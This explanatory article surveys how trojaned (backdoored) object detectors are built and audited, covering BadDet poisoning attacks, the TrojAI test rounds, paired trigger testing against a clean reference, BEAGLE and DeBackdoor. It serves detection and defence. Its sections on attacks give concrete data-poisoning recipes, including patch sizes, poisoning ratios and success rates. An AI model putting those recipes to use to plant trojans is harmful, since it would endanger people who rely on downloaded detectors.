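# Detecting trojaned object detectors by trigger probing and comparison with clean models

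## How an object detector works and how a trojan changes it

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class name such as "car" and a score. Driving systems, surveillance cameras and baggage scanners rely on detectors. Training one takes many labelled images and a lot of computing, so many teams download a trained network from a public model hub, which means trusting whoever trained it. A trojan, which most papers call a "backdoor", is behaviour that an attacker hides in a network and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be an object or a condition of the scene, but in most of the research it is a small patch, like a digital sticker.

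In *ODSCAN*, for example, Cheng, Shen and colleagues used KITTI, a collection of street scenes for autonomous driving research, to train ten detectors in which a trigger causes pedestrians to be labeled as cars, and ten clean ones for comparison. The models averaged 0.693 on mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for detectors, close to the 0.73 they cite from the literature. The trigger worked 92.7% of the time. Someone who downloaded one of the trojaned detectors and measured its accuracy on ordinary street scenes would have seen little wrong.

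An auditor who receives such a detector has to elicit the hidden behaviour or find some other trace of it. The most direct way is to stamp candidate triggers (patterns that might activate a trojan) on clean images and compare the shift in the detector's predictions with the shift in a clean detector's predictions. How much of that shift the auditor can measure depends on which part of the detector's computation they can observe.

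### From thousands of boxes to a handful

SSD (single shot multibox detector), a widely used design, produces 8,732 boxes in one pass through the network for any image of 300 by 300 pixels, regardless of what the image shows. Each box has four coordinates, a predicted class and a confidence between 0 and 1. Most boxes cover nothing of interest, and the network assigns those to an extra "background" class that is excluded from the output.

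The detector then removes boxes in two steps. First, a confidence filter removes every box below a threshold, usually 0.05. Then non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates. If two boxes of the same class overlap too much, NMS keeps only the more confident one. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the limit is usually 0.5. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a picture of a bear, where four of the boxes are labelled kite with confidence 0.01, bear with 0.02, bear with 0.73 and bear with 0.92. The filter removes the first two. The other two have an IoU of about 0.7, calculated from their coordinates, so NMS removes the less confident one and leaves a single box for the bear. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, an SSD detector keeps an average of eight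 boxes per image after both steps.

Both steps either keep a box or discard it. This matters for an audit because a patch may raise a background box's confidence in the class "car" from almost zero to 0.04 without changing the final output. NMS also compares boxes only within a class, so a false "car" box can overlap a correct "person" box without either being removed. To replace a person with a car, a trojan therefore has to both lower the "person" score and raise the "car" score.

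The full set of boxes before these deletions is called the pre-NMS predictions, and different types of detector produce them differently. One-stage detectors, such as SSD and the YOLO family, compute boxes and classes together. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might hold an object of any class; a second component then classifies each region and adjusts its box. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, point out that both types produce pre-NMS predictions, so an audit of those predictions can cover both. An audit that looks for disagreement between the two components can't be used on a YOLO model, which doesn't have them. A third type, DETR, uses a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It is relevant here mainly because the US government's tests, described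 below, include it.

### What a trojan does to the boxes

An attacker usually plants a trojan through the training data. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of a traffic sign classifier whose attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". A detector's labels include boxes as well as classes, so an attacker has more to edit. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which *BadDet+* (2026) calls the seminal work on trojans in object detection, described four attacks that exploit this. Cheng and colleagues later sorted these and newer attacks into four categories by effect.

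The notation here is simplified from theirs. D(x) is the final list of (box, class) pairs for an image x, and x⊕τ is the same image with the trigger τ stamped on it. The attacked object has the box b and belongs to the victim class v. The trojan makes the detector report the target class t. F is the place where a false box appears.

| Effect | What holds when the trigger is present | Attack in *BadDet* | Name in the TrojAI tests |
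|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | (b, t) ∈ D(x⊕τ) | Regional and global misclassification (RMA, GMA) | Misclassification |
| Disappearance | (b, v) ∉ D(x⊕τ) | Object disappearance (ODA) | Evasion |
| Appearance | (F, t) ∈ D(x⊕τ) | Object generation (OGA) | Injection |
| Box shift | (b, v) ∉ D(x⊕τ) and (F, v) ∈ D(x⊕τ) | None | Localization |

The false box F may appear at a fixed place in the image, at some distance from the victim object, or on the trigger itself. Cheng and colleagues define all four effects as the pair (b, v) leaving the output and the pair (F, t) entering it. In a misclassification, F is the same box as b. In a disappearance the target class is background, and in an appearance the victim class is background. A box shift is also a change of class, because the network classifies the original box as background and a neighbouring box, already among the 8,732, as the object.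 A search for triggers can therefore treat every effect as a misclassification between two classes, one of which may be background. Cheng and colleagues say that the definition summarises existing attacks and that they do not claim it will fit future ones.

The meaning of "target class" varies between papers. Chan and colleagues use it for the class whose objects go undetected in a disappearance attack, which is the victim class in the notation above.

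Their experiments also indicate how hard each effect is to plant. They trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 detectors on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection with 20 classes, with a chessboard patch as the trigger and "person" as the class to forge or erase. For object generation, they stamped a patch of 9 by 9 pixels at a random spot in 10% of the training images and added a false "person" box around it to the labels. For regional misclassification, they put a patch of 29 by 29 pixels in the corner of each object's box and changed the object's class but not its box. For global misclassification, they put a single patch of 49 by 49 pixels in the corner of the image and relabelled every object. For disappearance, they stamped the patch on people and deleted those people from the labels.

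Chan and colleagues scored each attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the trigger produces the intended wrong output. Depending on the detector and dataset, ASR was 95.4% to 98.3% for object generation, 59.4% to 88.2% for regional misclassification, 55.3% to 80.0% for disappearance, and 47.4% to 75.7% for global misclassification. They argue that object generation is easier because a network can memorise the chessboard trigger as a person, whereas to erase a real person it must learn to offset that person's features. In the global attack, the trigger and the object may also be far apart.

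The same trojan could have a different ASR depending on how successes are counted. Chan and colleagues count boxes, while Cheng and colleagues count images. In Chan and colleagues' test, a person counts as vanished once the confidence drops from above 0.5 to below it. A patch can also hide an object from a clean detector by covering part of it, so Chan and colleagues ran the disappearance test on clean detectors too and found an ASR below 5%.

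A trojan hardly changes a detector's accuracy on images without the trigger, measured here by mean average precision (mAP). To compute mAP, one ranks the boxes of each class by confidence and plots precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) against recall (the share of real objects found). The area under that curve is the average precision for the class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. A box usually counts as right if it has the correct class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the labelled object. When Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the global misclassification attack on synthetic street scenes, clean SSD models had an mAP of 0.849 and trojaned ones 0.847. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 0.967 and 0.959. The triggers worked 87.6% of the time on SSD and 95.7% on Faster R-CNN. A change of random seed could also shift mAP by less than 0.01, so a buyer would probably not reject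 a detector over such a difference.

Many users fine-tune a downloaded detector on their own images. This weakens some trojans but leaves others working, and the user can't know in advance which kind the model has. Chan and colleagues trained trojaned detectors on COCO and then fine-tuned them on clean VOC images. Object generation attacks still had an attack success rate of 93.8% on Faster R-CNN and 92.1% on YOLOv3, and disappearance attacks had 63.0% and 50.9%. The two misclassification attacks fell below 20%, which Chan and colleagues attribute to classes that look different in the two datasets. For example, "tv" in VOC includes computer monitors and laptops, and the attack still turned only about 5% of "tv" objects into people.

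Triggers have become more varied since 2022. *BadDet+* lists as triggers a basketball and a particular T-shirt that makes the detector miss its wearer. It also cites evidence that digitally pasted patches, like those in *BadDet*, transfer poorly to the physical world. In other attacks, the trigger is the presence of two ordinary objects together, such as a person and a traffic light. Scene-level attacks use one trigger to corrupt detections across the whole image. The terms for attack effects have stayed fairly stable, and *ODPure* (2026) still uses misclassification, disappearance and generation.

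### What an auditor can see

Audits need different amounts of access to the detector, which can be grouped into four levels. At the lowest level, the auditor submits images and gets back only the final boxes with class names. The auditor can then count objects that vanish, appear, move or change class, but can't tell a trigger that nearly works from one that does nothing.

Confidence scores can reveal a pattern that only partly triggers a trojan, at least when the detector doesn't delete the affected boxes. In the disappearance attacks of Chan and colleagues, the average confidence of the affected people fell from above 0.75 to below 0.22. If a weaker pattern had lowered it just to 0.6, only an auditor with access to the scores could have noticed.

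An auditor with access to the pre-NMS predictions also sees boxes that never reach the output. Cheng and colleagues tested a partly reconstructed trigger on an SSD model with an object-appearance trojan. Every background box stayed below the output threshold, but a few stood out, and those were the likely places for the false object. Wang and colleagues assume access to these predictions but not to the model's weights. They also require a small set of clean images and the number of objects of each class in the training data. Some publishers release these counts even when they keep the images private.

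The highest level of access is to the model's weights and gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which each pixel should change to raise the score of a chosen box, so the auditor can build a trigger step by step instead of guessing. The confidence filter and NMS either keep or delete each box, which breaks this calculation, so gradient methods work on the predictions before those steps. Cheng and colleagues assume this access, along with about 20 clean images per class. Anyone who has downloaded a model file has all four levels. A company that rents a detector through a vendor's interface may have only the first or the first two, which is usually called black-box access. At every level, the auditor lacks the trigger and the poisoned images.

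Auditing a detector means checking whether the model itself is trojaned, whereas Detector Cleanse, the defence that Chan and colleagues propose, flags suspicious images at run time. For every box that a deployed detector reports, it blends the region with 100 snippets of clean objects and measures how far the class probabilities spread. The prediction for an ordinary object varies as the blended content changes. A trigger that forges a class keeps the prediction stable, while a disappearance trigger spreads the probabilities more than usual, so the method flags unusually low or high spread. On Faster R-CNN with VOC images, at the middle of three settings, it sorted clean from poisoned images with an accuracy of 82.6% to 91.0%, depending on the attack. But it can detect a trigger only when an attacker presents one, so it can't expose a trojaned model that has so far received only clean images.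 Cheng and colleagues give the same reason for setting run-time methods aside when the question is whether the model itself is trojaned.

### The TrojAI rounds as test beds

Most figures on how well audits of detectors work come partly from tests on models from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of rounds in which research teams wrote programs to tell trojaned models from clean ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained the models and ran the tests. Two of the rounds covered object detection.

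| | Round 10 (2022) | Round 13 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | COCO photographs | Synthetic traffic signs on street backgrounds; DOTA_v2 aerial images |
| Detectors | SSD, Faster R-CNN | SSD, Faster R-CNN, and DETR on synthetic images only |
| Trojan effects | Misclassification, evasion | The same two, plus localization and injection |
| Models for training, test and holdout (Reese and colleagues) | 144, 144, 144 | 121, 185, 180 |
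| Time limit | 10 minutes per model | 10 minutes per model |

Teams could study the training models and were told which ones were trojaned. For the official result, they submitted a packaged program, which NIST ran on hidden models without a network connection or anyone from the team operating it. The time limit ruled out many scanning methods. Cheng and colleagues report that several scanners adapted from image classification needed about 50 hours to check a single detector.

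Round 13 was designed to be the harder of the two. Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, announced it as a study of detectors with more spare capacity than those trained on COCO. Such networks use less of their size for the task itself and may have more room for a trojan. According to NIST's documentation of the round, *object-detection-feb2023*, some triggers affect only the object they sit on and others affect every object of the victim class. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a patch on one zebra deletes that zebra's box but leaves the boxes of the other zebras in place. Some polygons work only in one part of the object, or only in the right colour, texture or shape, and the same polygon can lead to different target classes depending on where it lies. NIST also inserted spurious triggers, which have no effect on the output, and put some of them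 in clean models. A scanner that only detects whether a network was trained on images with odd polygons will therefore raise false alarms.

Teams' programs had to give a probability that each model was trojaned, and the leaderboard showed two scores. One is ROC-AUC, the probability that a scanner scores a random trojaned model above a random clean one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About half of the models were trojaned, but ROC-AUC does not depend on that proportion, so it does not indicate how often an alarm would be right among ordinary downloads, where trojans are presumably much rarer. The other score is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply as a scanner assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer. Answering 0.5 for every model scores 0.693, and the goal in round 13 was to get below 0.34. Cheng and colleagues add that the trojaned models in both rounds had an ASR above 0.9,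 so the rounds did not test whether scanners can find weak trojans.

The published model counts for round 13 disagree. NIST lists 128 models for training, 192 for the test and 192 for the holdout set, while the final report lists 121, 185 and 180. Cheng and colleagues write that teams received 185 training models, 96 clean and 89 trojaned, but "training" is probably a mistake, since that total matches the test set in the final report. The percentages in their own results fit 121 models, 64 clean and 57 trojaned, which is the size of the training set. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the catalogue entry for the training data, lists half of 128 models, or 64, as trojaned. On these numbers, the training and test sets each have all their clean models but are missing seven trojaned ones. NIST's pages probably give the planned design, and the final report gives what was left after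 some trojaned models failed the quality checks, though neither source confirms this. For round 10, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022) and the final report agree on 144 training models.

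## Testing a candidate trigger on a suspect and a clean detector

An auditor with a candidate trigger can stamp it on ordinary images and compare the suspect detector's output with and without it. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) states the premise for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. If an image contains the trigger, a trojaned classifier gives the attacker's label with high probability, while a clean classifier still gives the correct label with high probability because it never learned to connect the pattern with anything.

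The gap should be wide, since an attacker wants the trigger to work reliably. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues note in *DeBackdoor* (2025) that most attacks on classifiers require a trigger that succeeds on more than 95% of images. Wang and colleagues included a trojaned detector in their test pool only if its mAP was above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on images with the trigger. These figures describe trojans that researchers choose to study, and a real attacker might accept a less reliable trigger.

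In Chan and colleagues' disappearance attacks, trojaned and clean detectors differed by at least 50 points. A few dozen images are enough to detect a difference that large.

The test also works with black-box access, because it uses only the detector's final boxes. When it succeeds, the auditor has a pattern that anyone can stamp on new images to reproduce the failure. Popovic and colleagues argue that a trigger with a high success rate is effectively a vulnerability, whether it was planted or arose by accident. A buyer could reject a detector for that reason alone.

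No published audit appears to have compared a suspect detector with a clean one on a list of candidate triggers. Chan and colleagues ran their patch on clean detectors, but only to check a trigger they had planted themselves. An auditor therefore has to assemble the test from parts that researchers have tried separately.

### Running the test

The auditor needs the suspect detector and, as a clean reference, one trusted detector that reports the same classes. Other differences between the two can distort the result.

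The images should be labeled and show objects of every class that a trojan might act on. They should not already contain the candidate trigger, which takes some care when the trigger is an everyday object, such as the mug seen from several angles in *DETOUR* (2026). Both detectors should also find most of the objects in the unstamped images, because the trigger can't make an object vanish if the detector already misses it.

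The auditor then stamps the candidate at several sizes and positions, chosen in advance, because a test at only one size may miss a trojan that works well at another. According to *BadDet+*, researchers have mostly tested triggers of a fixed size at a single position, although a real sticker looks smaller from further away and can sit anywhere on an object. On COCO, one disappearance attack trained with triggers of a single size erased 32% to 38% of objects, depending on the detector, while a version trained with triggers of random sizes erased 55% to 80%.

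Most placements should be on or near an object. Cheng and colleagues observe in *ODSCAN* that a trigger far from the box it is meant to affect can hardly cause the same error across many scenes. Scene-level attacks are an exception, so at least one placement should be far from every object.

The auditor runs both detectors on each stamped image and its unstamped original, with the same confidence threshold and NMS limit, which gives four lists of boxes for each pair of images. To compare a list with the labels, the auditor first pairs each labelled object, where possible, with one box of the right class that has an IoU of at least 0.5. Whatever remains unpaired goes into one of four counts, taken in the order of this table.

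| Count | What remains after the first pairing | Trojan effect it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled | An object and a box of the wrong class, with an IoU of at least 0.5 | Misclassification |
| Moved | An object and a nearby box of the right class, with an IoU below 0.5 | Box shift |
| Lost | An object with no box | Disappearance |
| New | A box with no object | Appearance, or a misclassification that leaves the right label in place |

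The counts need to be kept separate because a trojan can greatly change one and barely change another. *BadDet+* reports that when an FCOS detector (a one-stage design) was trojaned with the regional misclassification attack from *BadDet*, 99.45% of the objects with a trigger received a box of the target class. But 75.94% also kept a box of their true class, since NMS doesn't delete overlapping boxes of different classes. An auditor who checked only whether the true label survived would have seen an error on about a quarter of the objects and missed the false boxes on the rest, which would have appeared only in the count of new boxes.

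A fall in mAP is a poor substitute for these counts. *BadDet+* describes a disappearance attack that produced duplicate boxes and "phantom" boxes near the objects it was meant to erase. These extra boxes lower mAP even when the detector still finds the object, so the drop overstates how many objects vanish. *CIS-BA* (2025), which presents an attack for use in real scenes, likewise reports separate success rates for misclassified and undetected people.

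### The excess effect

Let e be an error rate, such as the share of labelled people that a detector loses. The auditor measures e on both detectors, with and without the candidate trigger, and calculates:

excess = [e(suspect, trigger) − e(suspect, no trigger)] − [e(reference, trigger) − e(reference, no trigger)]

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real audit.

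| | People lost without the trigger | People lost with the trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 6% | 88% | 82 points |
| Clean reference | 5% | 9% | 4 points |
| Excess | | | 78 points |

Subtracting the suspect's error rate without the trigger removes its ordinary mistakes. The suspect misses 6% of the people in the images even without the trigger, because they are small, dark or half hidden. Some definitions of attack success rate omit this correction. Popovic and colleagues count every image that receives the target label, including those that already belonged to the target class. On a test set with ten classes of equal size, a perfect classifier would then have a 10% success rate for a patch that does nothing. They consider the difference small when the success rate is close to 100%, which is true, but an auditor also has to interpret weak responses.

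The four-point change in the reference detector estimates how much the patch affects a detector without a trojan. A patch can affect even a clean detector because it hides part of a person, adds sharp edges and may look like part of another object. Without a reference, the auditor would know that the patch raised the suspect's losses by 82 points but would have to guess how much of that increase would occur in any detector.

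This correction fails when the patch covers too much of the object. Suppose the auditor enlarges the patch until the reference loses 90% of people, 85 points more than without the patch. The suspect already loses 6% without the patch, so its losses can rise by at most 94 points, and the excess can't be more than 9 points even if the trojan works every time. A large patch can also produce a false alarm if the suspect is worse than the reference at detecting partly hidden people, because the excess will then be positive without any trojan.

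Cheng and colleagues exclude triggers that cover the whole object from their definition of an attack. An auditor could also discard any patch size that raises the reference's error rate by more than, say, 10 points. The auditor can then stamp the patch beside the person instead of on them. If the suspect still misses the person and the reference doesn't, the miss can't be due to the patch covering the person. A negative result there is weaker evidence, because some of NIST's triggers work only on a particular part of the object.

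The auditor should calculate the excess separately for each of the four counts. New boxes have no labelled object to serve as a denominator, so for them e can be the share of images with at least one new box. An auditor who can see confidence scores can also replace e with the average drop in the confidence of the correct boxes. This measure is more sensitive to a candidate that only resembles the real trigger.

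### Random patches, chance and repeated tests

Besides comparing how the two detectors respond to the candidate trigger, the auditor needs to know how the suspect responds to other patterns, because it may simply be sensitive to patches of any kind. As a control, the auditor stamps random patches of the same size in the same places on the same images, then runs the stamped images through both detectors.

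Suppose 99 random patches in the illustrative audit give an excess between −2 and 6 points. The candidate's 78 points is then the largest of 100 values, which would have a 1 in 100 chance of happening if the candidate were just another random patch. It helps to include patches that share some of the candidate's features, such as a version with its pixels shuffled, which keeps the colours and the covered area but destroys the design. For a trigger made of real objects, the control is a scene with similar objects that don't form the trigger. *CIS-BA* uses such scenes to measure a "false trigger rate", the share of video frames without the trigger in which the attack still activates.

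Random patches can affect a trojaned detector too. The *ODSCAN* scanner first stamps arbitrary patches on or near objects and records which wrong classes gain the most. Cheng and colleagues explain that poisoning leaves the victim and target classes separated by only a small trigger, so almost any disturbance can push an object partway towards the target class. The scanner then starts a gradient search from the five strongest pairs of classes. They warn that these responses alone do not distinguish trojaned detectors from clean ones, because some patches also change a clean detector's output. In the paired test, an auditor should therefore rank the candidate trigger among the random patches rather than subtract their average effect, which might include some of the trojan's effect.

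The excess also needs a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data (unrelated to a detector's confidence scores). Suppose the percentages in the example come from 200 images with one person each. If the four error rates were independent, the variance of the excess would be the sum of e(1 − e)/200 over each error rate e, giving a standard error of 3.8 points and a 95% interval of about 78 ± 7.5 points. With only 20 images, the interval would be about 78 ± 24 points, still well above zero.

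The four rates aren't independent because they come from the same images, so the bootstrap is a better method. The auditor draws 200 images at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the excess. After repeating this several thousand times, the auditor takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole images is better than drawing single objects, because objects in the same image share its lighting and background and tend to be missed together.

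A real audit would run many tests. For example, 50 candidate triggers, three sizes, five placements, 80 victim classes and four counts give 240,000 combinations. At the usual 5% level, about 12,000 of them would look significant even if the suspect were clean. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. A result must then lie at least about 5.2 standard errors from zero to count as significant.

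A strong trojan easily exceeds this threshold, as the 78 points in the example are about 20 standard errors, but a weak one may not. If the trigger raised the suspect's losses only to 30%, the excess would be 20 points, or about 4.5 standard errors on 200 images, which would not be significant after the correction. The auditor can recover some of that sensitivity by splitting the images in half, using the first half to choose, say, the ten strongest combinations and the second half to test only those ten. The correction then divides by 10 instead of 240,000.

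An auditor could also compare the largest excess in the whole audit with the largest excess that the same procedure finds in each of several clean detectors. This accounts for the number of tests without a formula, because each clean detector had as many chances to produce a large excess. If the suspect were clean and of the same kind as 19 clean detectors, its largest excess would have a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all of theirs. An auditor with only one reference detector could instead repeat the audit with 50 random patches in place of the 50 candidates and record the largest excess each time.

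*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) applies the same idea to a network's weights, without stamping any triggers. The method takes each model's highest score over the part of the network it scans, and sets the alarm threshold at the highest such score among held-out clean models. This flagged every trojaned model in the paper, but also two of six clean models in one run. Those two scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold because they had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms and still caught all the trojaned models. A threshold set from clean models can therefore wrongly flag another clean model that differs only in a training setting.

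### Where candidate triggers come from

A clean result covers only the triggers the user tested. The most promising triggers to test are those found in past attacks. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) expect an attacker who has developed a new kind of trojan to use it on many models, much as attackers exploit one type of software bug in many programs. If a user finds a trojaned detector, its trigger is therefore worth testing on every other model from the same publisher or trained on the same data.

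Published attacks supply more candidate triggers. An auditor can copy the chessboard patch from *BadDet* or the coloured polygons from the TrojAI rounds in minutes. Objects such as the mug in *DETOUR* or the basketball mentioned in *BadDet+* take more work, because the auditor has to insert them from several angles or photograph them in place. The trigger in *CIS-BA* depends on how objects interact in space, so no patch can reproduce it. An auditor would have to film something similar to the paper's test videos, which vary the lighting, distance and viewing angle. Attackers can also read these papers and avoid the published triggers, so testing copies of them will mostly catch careless attackers.

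The remaining source is images from an attack. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) presents a run-time method that flags suspicious images using only a detector's final output and a set of publicly available backgrounds and objects. The auditor must still find the trigger in a flagged image, and could use a simple procedure from Fu and colleagues, who also work on flagging images at run time. They cut a region out of the suspicious image and paste it at the same position into at most 30 clean images. If nearly all of the pasted images receive the suspicious image's label, the region probably contains the trigger. They repeat this with 16 regions of different sizes around the centre of the image.

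The procedure was developed for classifiers. On a detector, it would have trouble distinguishing a trigger from a real object, because a region that contains a real car correctly adds a "car" box to every image. The paired test can resolve this. The clean reference will also detect the real car, so the excess stays near zero. If the region instead contains a trigger that causes a false "car" detection, only the suspect will produce the box.

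### Recovering triggers with BEAGLE

Cheng and colleagues developed BEAGLE to extract the trigger itself rather than just the region around it. They tested it only on image classifiers. BEAGLE needs the trojaned model, about ten attack images, 100 clean images, the victim and target classes, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which can produce realistic pictures.

For a patch or an overlay, the method treats an attack image as a mixture of the original image x and the trigger t:

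x⊕t = x·(1 − m) + t·m

The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. It is 1 where the trigger replaces the image, 0 where the image is intact, and in between where the two blend. Anyone who knew t and m could solve the equation for x, and anyone who knew x could work out the trigger. BEAGLE starts with neither, so it improves its estimates of both in turn:

1. It removes a rough guess of the trigger from the attack image.
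2. The GAN turns the noisy remainder into a realistic picture, which becomes the estimate of the original.
3. Removing that picture from the attack image gives a better estimate of the trigger.
4. BEAGLE stamps the new trigger on the estimated original and on the clean images, then adjusts both estimates to reduce the errors that remain.

The adjustment in the last step uses gradients to pursue three goals: the estimated original should receive its correct label, every image with the new trigger should receive the target label, and the restamped original should look like the captured attack image. For triggers that change the whole picture, as a photo filter does, BEAGLE replaces the mixture with a function that calculates each pixel from the 3 by 3 block around it. It tries both the mixture and the function for a few steps and keeps the one that works better.

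Across ten types of attack, the triggers BEAGLE recovered had an average ASR of 96% on new images. Februus, an older method that cuts out the area with the most influence on the classification, reached 45%. Even when five of the ten attack images were ordinary misclassifications, BEAGLE's triggers still had an ASR of around 90%. With 10 clean images instead of 100, a small patch kept an ASR of 100%, while WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, fell from 90% to 28%. The patch result is encouraging for detectors, since their triggers are usually patches, but the method would also have to handle bounding boxes and several objects per image.

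A recovered trigger can work on a different model if both carry the same trojan. Cheng and colleagues planted identical triggers in two classifiers with different architectures, one for everyday objects and one for German traffic signs. They recovered each trigger from one classifier and stamped it on images for the other. Nearly all of the ten attacks still had a high success rate.

They then tried the harder task of finding unknown trojans of a known type. For each of five types, they mixed 20 trojaned classifiers with 20 clean ones and stamped images with triggers that BEAGLE had recovered from other models. They considered a classifier trojaned if any trigger had an ASR above a cut-off, such as 0.7. They used the cut-off that gave the best results for each type, which a real auditor couldn't do. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

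| Type of trojan | Accuracy when stamping recovered triggers | Accuracy of scanners built from them |
|---|---|---|
| Patch that affects every class | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Patch that affects one victim class | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Nashville photo filter | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Toaster photo filter | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| WaNet warping | 0.58 | 0.95 |

For patches, stamping was barely better than guessing. Cheng and colleagues explain that two models with the same type of trojan usually respond to different patches, which vary in shape, size, colour and position. Stamping probably worked better for photo filters because the Nashville filter is much the same in every model that uses it. The scanners in the last column take the typical size, position and appearance from the recovered triggers instead of stamping them, then use gradients to search for whatever trigger the new model has.

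The stamping experiment used only an ASR cut-off, without a clean reference model or random patches. Adding them would reduce false alarms from clean models that happen to respond to a patch, but would not make a trojaned model respond to the wrong trigger. The paired test should therefore work best on detectors that may share a trojan with one already identified, such as other models from the same publisher or fine-tuned copies of the same original.

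## Searching for an unknown trigger with queries alone

Stamping known triggers on images exposes a trojan only if one of them is close to the actual trigger. An auditor without a close match can search for a pattern that activates the trojan, using the suspect detector's outputs to decide what to try next.

The search needs only black-box access. Popovic and colleagues point out that a vendor may ship a model as a program that the buyer can run but not inspect, and the search also works on such a model. As with a known trigger, anyone can use a pattern found this way to reproduce the failure. The auditor should first confirm the pattern on images not used in the search, since a pattern fitted to a few images may not work on others.

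### The cost of trying every pattern

An auditor who tries 1,000 patterns at 3 sizes and 5 placements on each of 20 images makes 1,000 × 3 × 5 × 20 = 300,000 queries. If the interface handles ten images per second, the queries take more than eight hours.

But 1,000 patterns are a tiny fraction of those an attacker could have chosen. An 8 by 8 patch of black or white pixels can have 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 18 billion billion, and colour adds many more. An exhaustive search is therefore possible only over a short list of candidate patterns.

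A guided search starts with a random pattern, changes it slightly, and keeps the changes that increase its effect on the model. It relies on patterns that partly work, so the attack success rate is a poor guide because it can miss partial progress. If a change raises the probability of the target class from 0.1 to 0.3 on every image, the model may still label every image correctly, leaving the success rate at zero.

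### DeBackdoor: a search guided by probabilities

DeBackdoor (Popovic et al.) uses the probabilities a classifier assigns to its classes. The auditor needs one model, a few clean images and a set of templates. Each template describes in general terms how a trigger might alter an image and determines what the search can vary.

| Template | What the search varies | Time per target class |
|---|---|---|
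| Patch | Location, size and pattern of a block of pixels | 66 seconds |
| Blended image | A pattern laid over the whole image, and its strength at each pixel | 53 seconds |
| Warping (WaNet) | A small grid of displacements that bends the image | 18 seconds |
| Faint noise (LIRA) | A noise pattern with a tight limit on its strength | 9 seconds |

The times are for a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, and run on a single graphics processor.

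To score a candidate trigger, DeBackdoor measures how close each image comes to receiving the target label. Let x′ be a clean image x with the trigger added, t the target class, and σᵢ(x′) the probability of class i. The margin is

δ(x) = σₜ(x′) − max σᵢ(x′) over all i ≠ t

which is positive when the target class wins. The score, called the continuous attack success rate (cASR), is an average over b images:

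cASR = (1/b) Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(x)))

Each term rises smoothly with the margin between the target class and the highest-scoring other class. A very large λ makes the score nearly equal to the ordinary success rate, while λ = 0 gives every trigger a score of 0.5. Popovic and colleagues report the best results at λ = 0.6, with scores as high as 99.9%. However, because the margin lies between −1 and 1, the formula can only give scores between 0.35 and 0.65 at that λ. Their program may use raw class scores instead of probabilities, or scale λ differently. Anyone reimplementing the method from the formula would need to resolve this discrepancy first.

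The search procedure is simulated annealing:

1. Start with a random trigger.
2. Make a small random change, for example to the value of one pixel or to the patch's location or shape.
3. Add the new trigger to 32 clean images and compute the score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep the change anyway with a probability that starts near 1 and shrinks towards 0.
5. Repeat for 10,000 steps.

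Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape from a mediocre trigger that no single change can improve. Hill climbing, which accepts only improvements, would get stuck there. Popovic and colleagues also cite proofs that simulated annealing finds the best solution if it runs for long enough, but these proofs don't establish that 10,000 steps are enough for a particular model.

The auditor repeats the search for each target class and considers the model trojaned if any trigger scores above 95%. Some trojans affect only one victim class, or map each class to a different target. To find these, the auditor must take all 32 images from the same victim class and run a separate search for each pair of victim and target classes.

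One search takes at least 32 × 10,000 = 320,000 queries, slightly more than the exhaustive search above. This is practical on the auditor's own hardware, where a small classifier can process thousands of tiny images per second. Through an interface that handles ten images per second, the same search takes almost nine hours per target class and would cost $320 at an illustrative price of one dollar per thousand images.

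Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on 2,000 classifiers from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition from 2022, and it outperformed all 39 submissions. Its ROC-AUC was 1.0 for blended triggers on all four datasets and for patches on three of them. For patches on the fourth dataset, which contains handwritten digits, it was 0.9. Some of those patches covered 10 by 10 pixels in 28-by-28 images, large enough to redraw a digit, so the search also found effective patches for clean models.

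The 95% cut-off doesn't suit every template. In other tests, the average score for WaNet was at least 97.8% on trojaned models and at most 48.1% on clean ones. For LIRA, an attack that generates different noise for each image, the average on trojaned models was as low as 59.3% in one test, while clean models averaged 16% or less. The two groups were still perfectly separable, but a 95% cut-off would have missed many of the trojans. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the cut-off in such cases. An auditor with a single model can't tell how far to lower it, so it would help to run the same search on a clean reference model for comparison.

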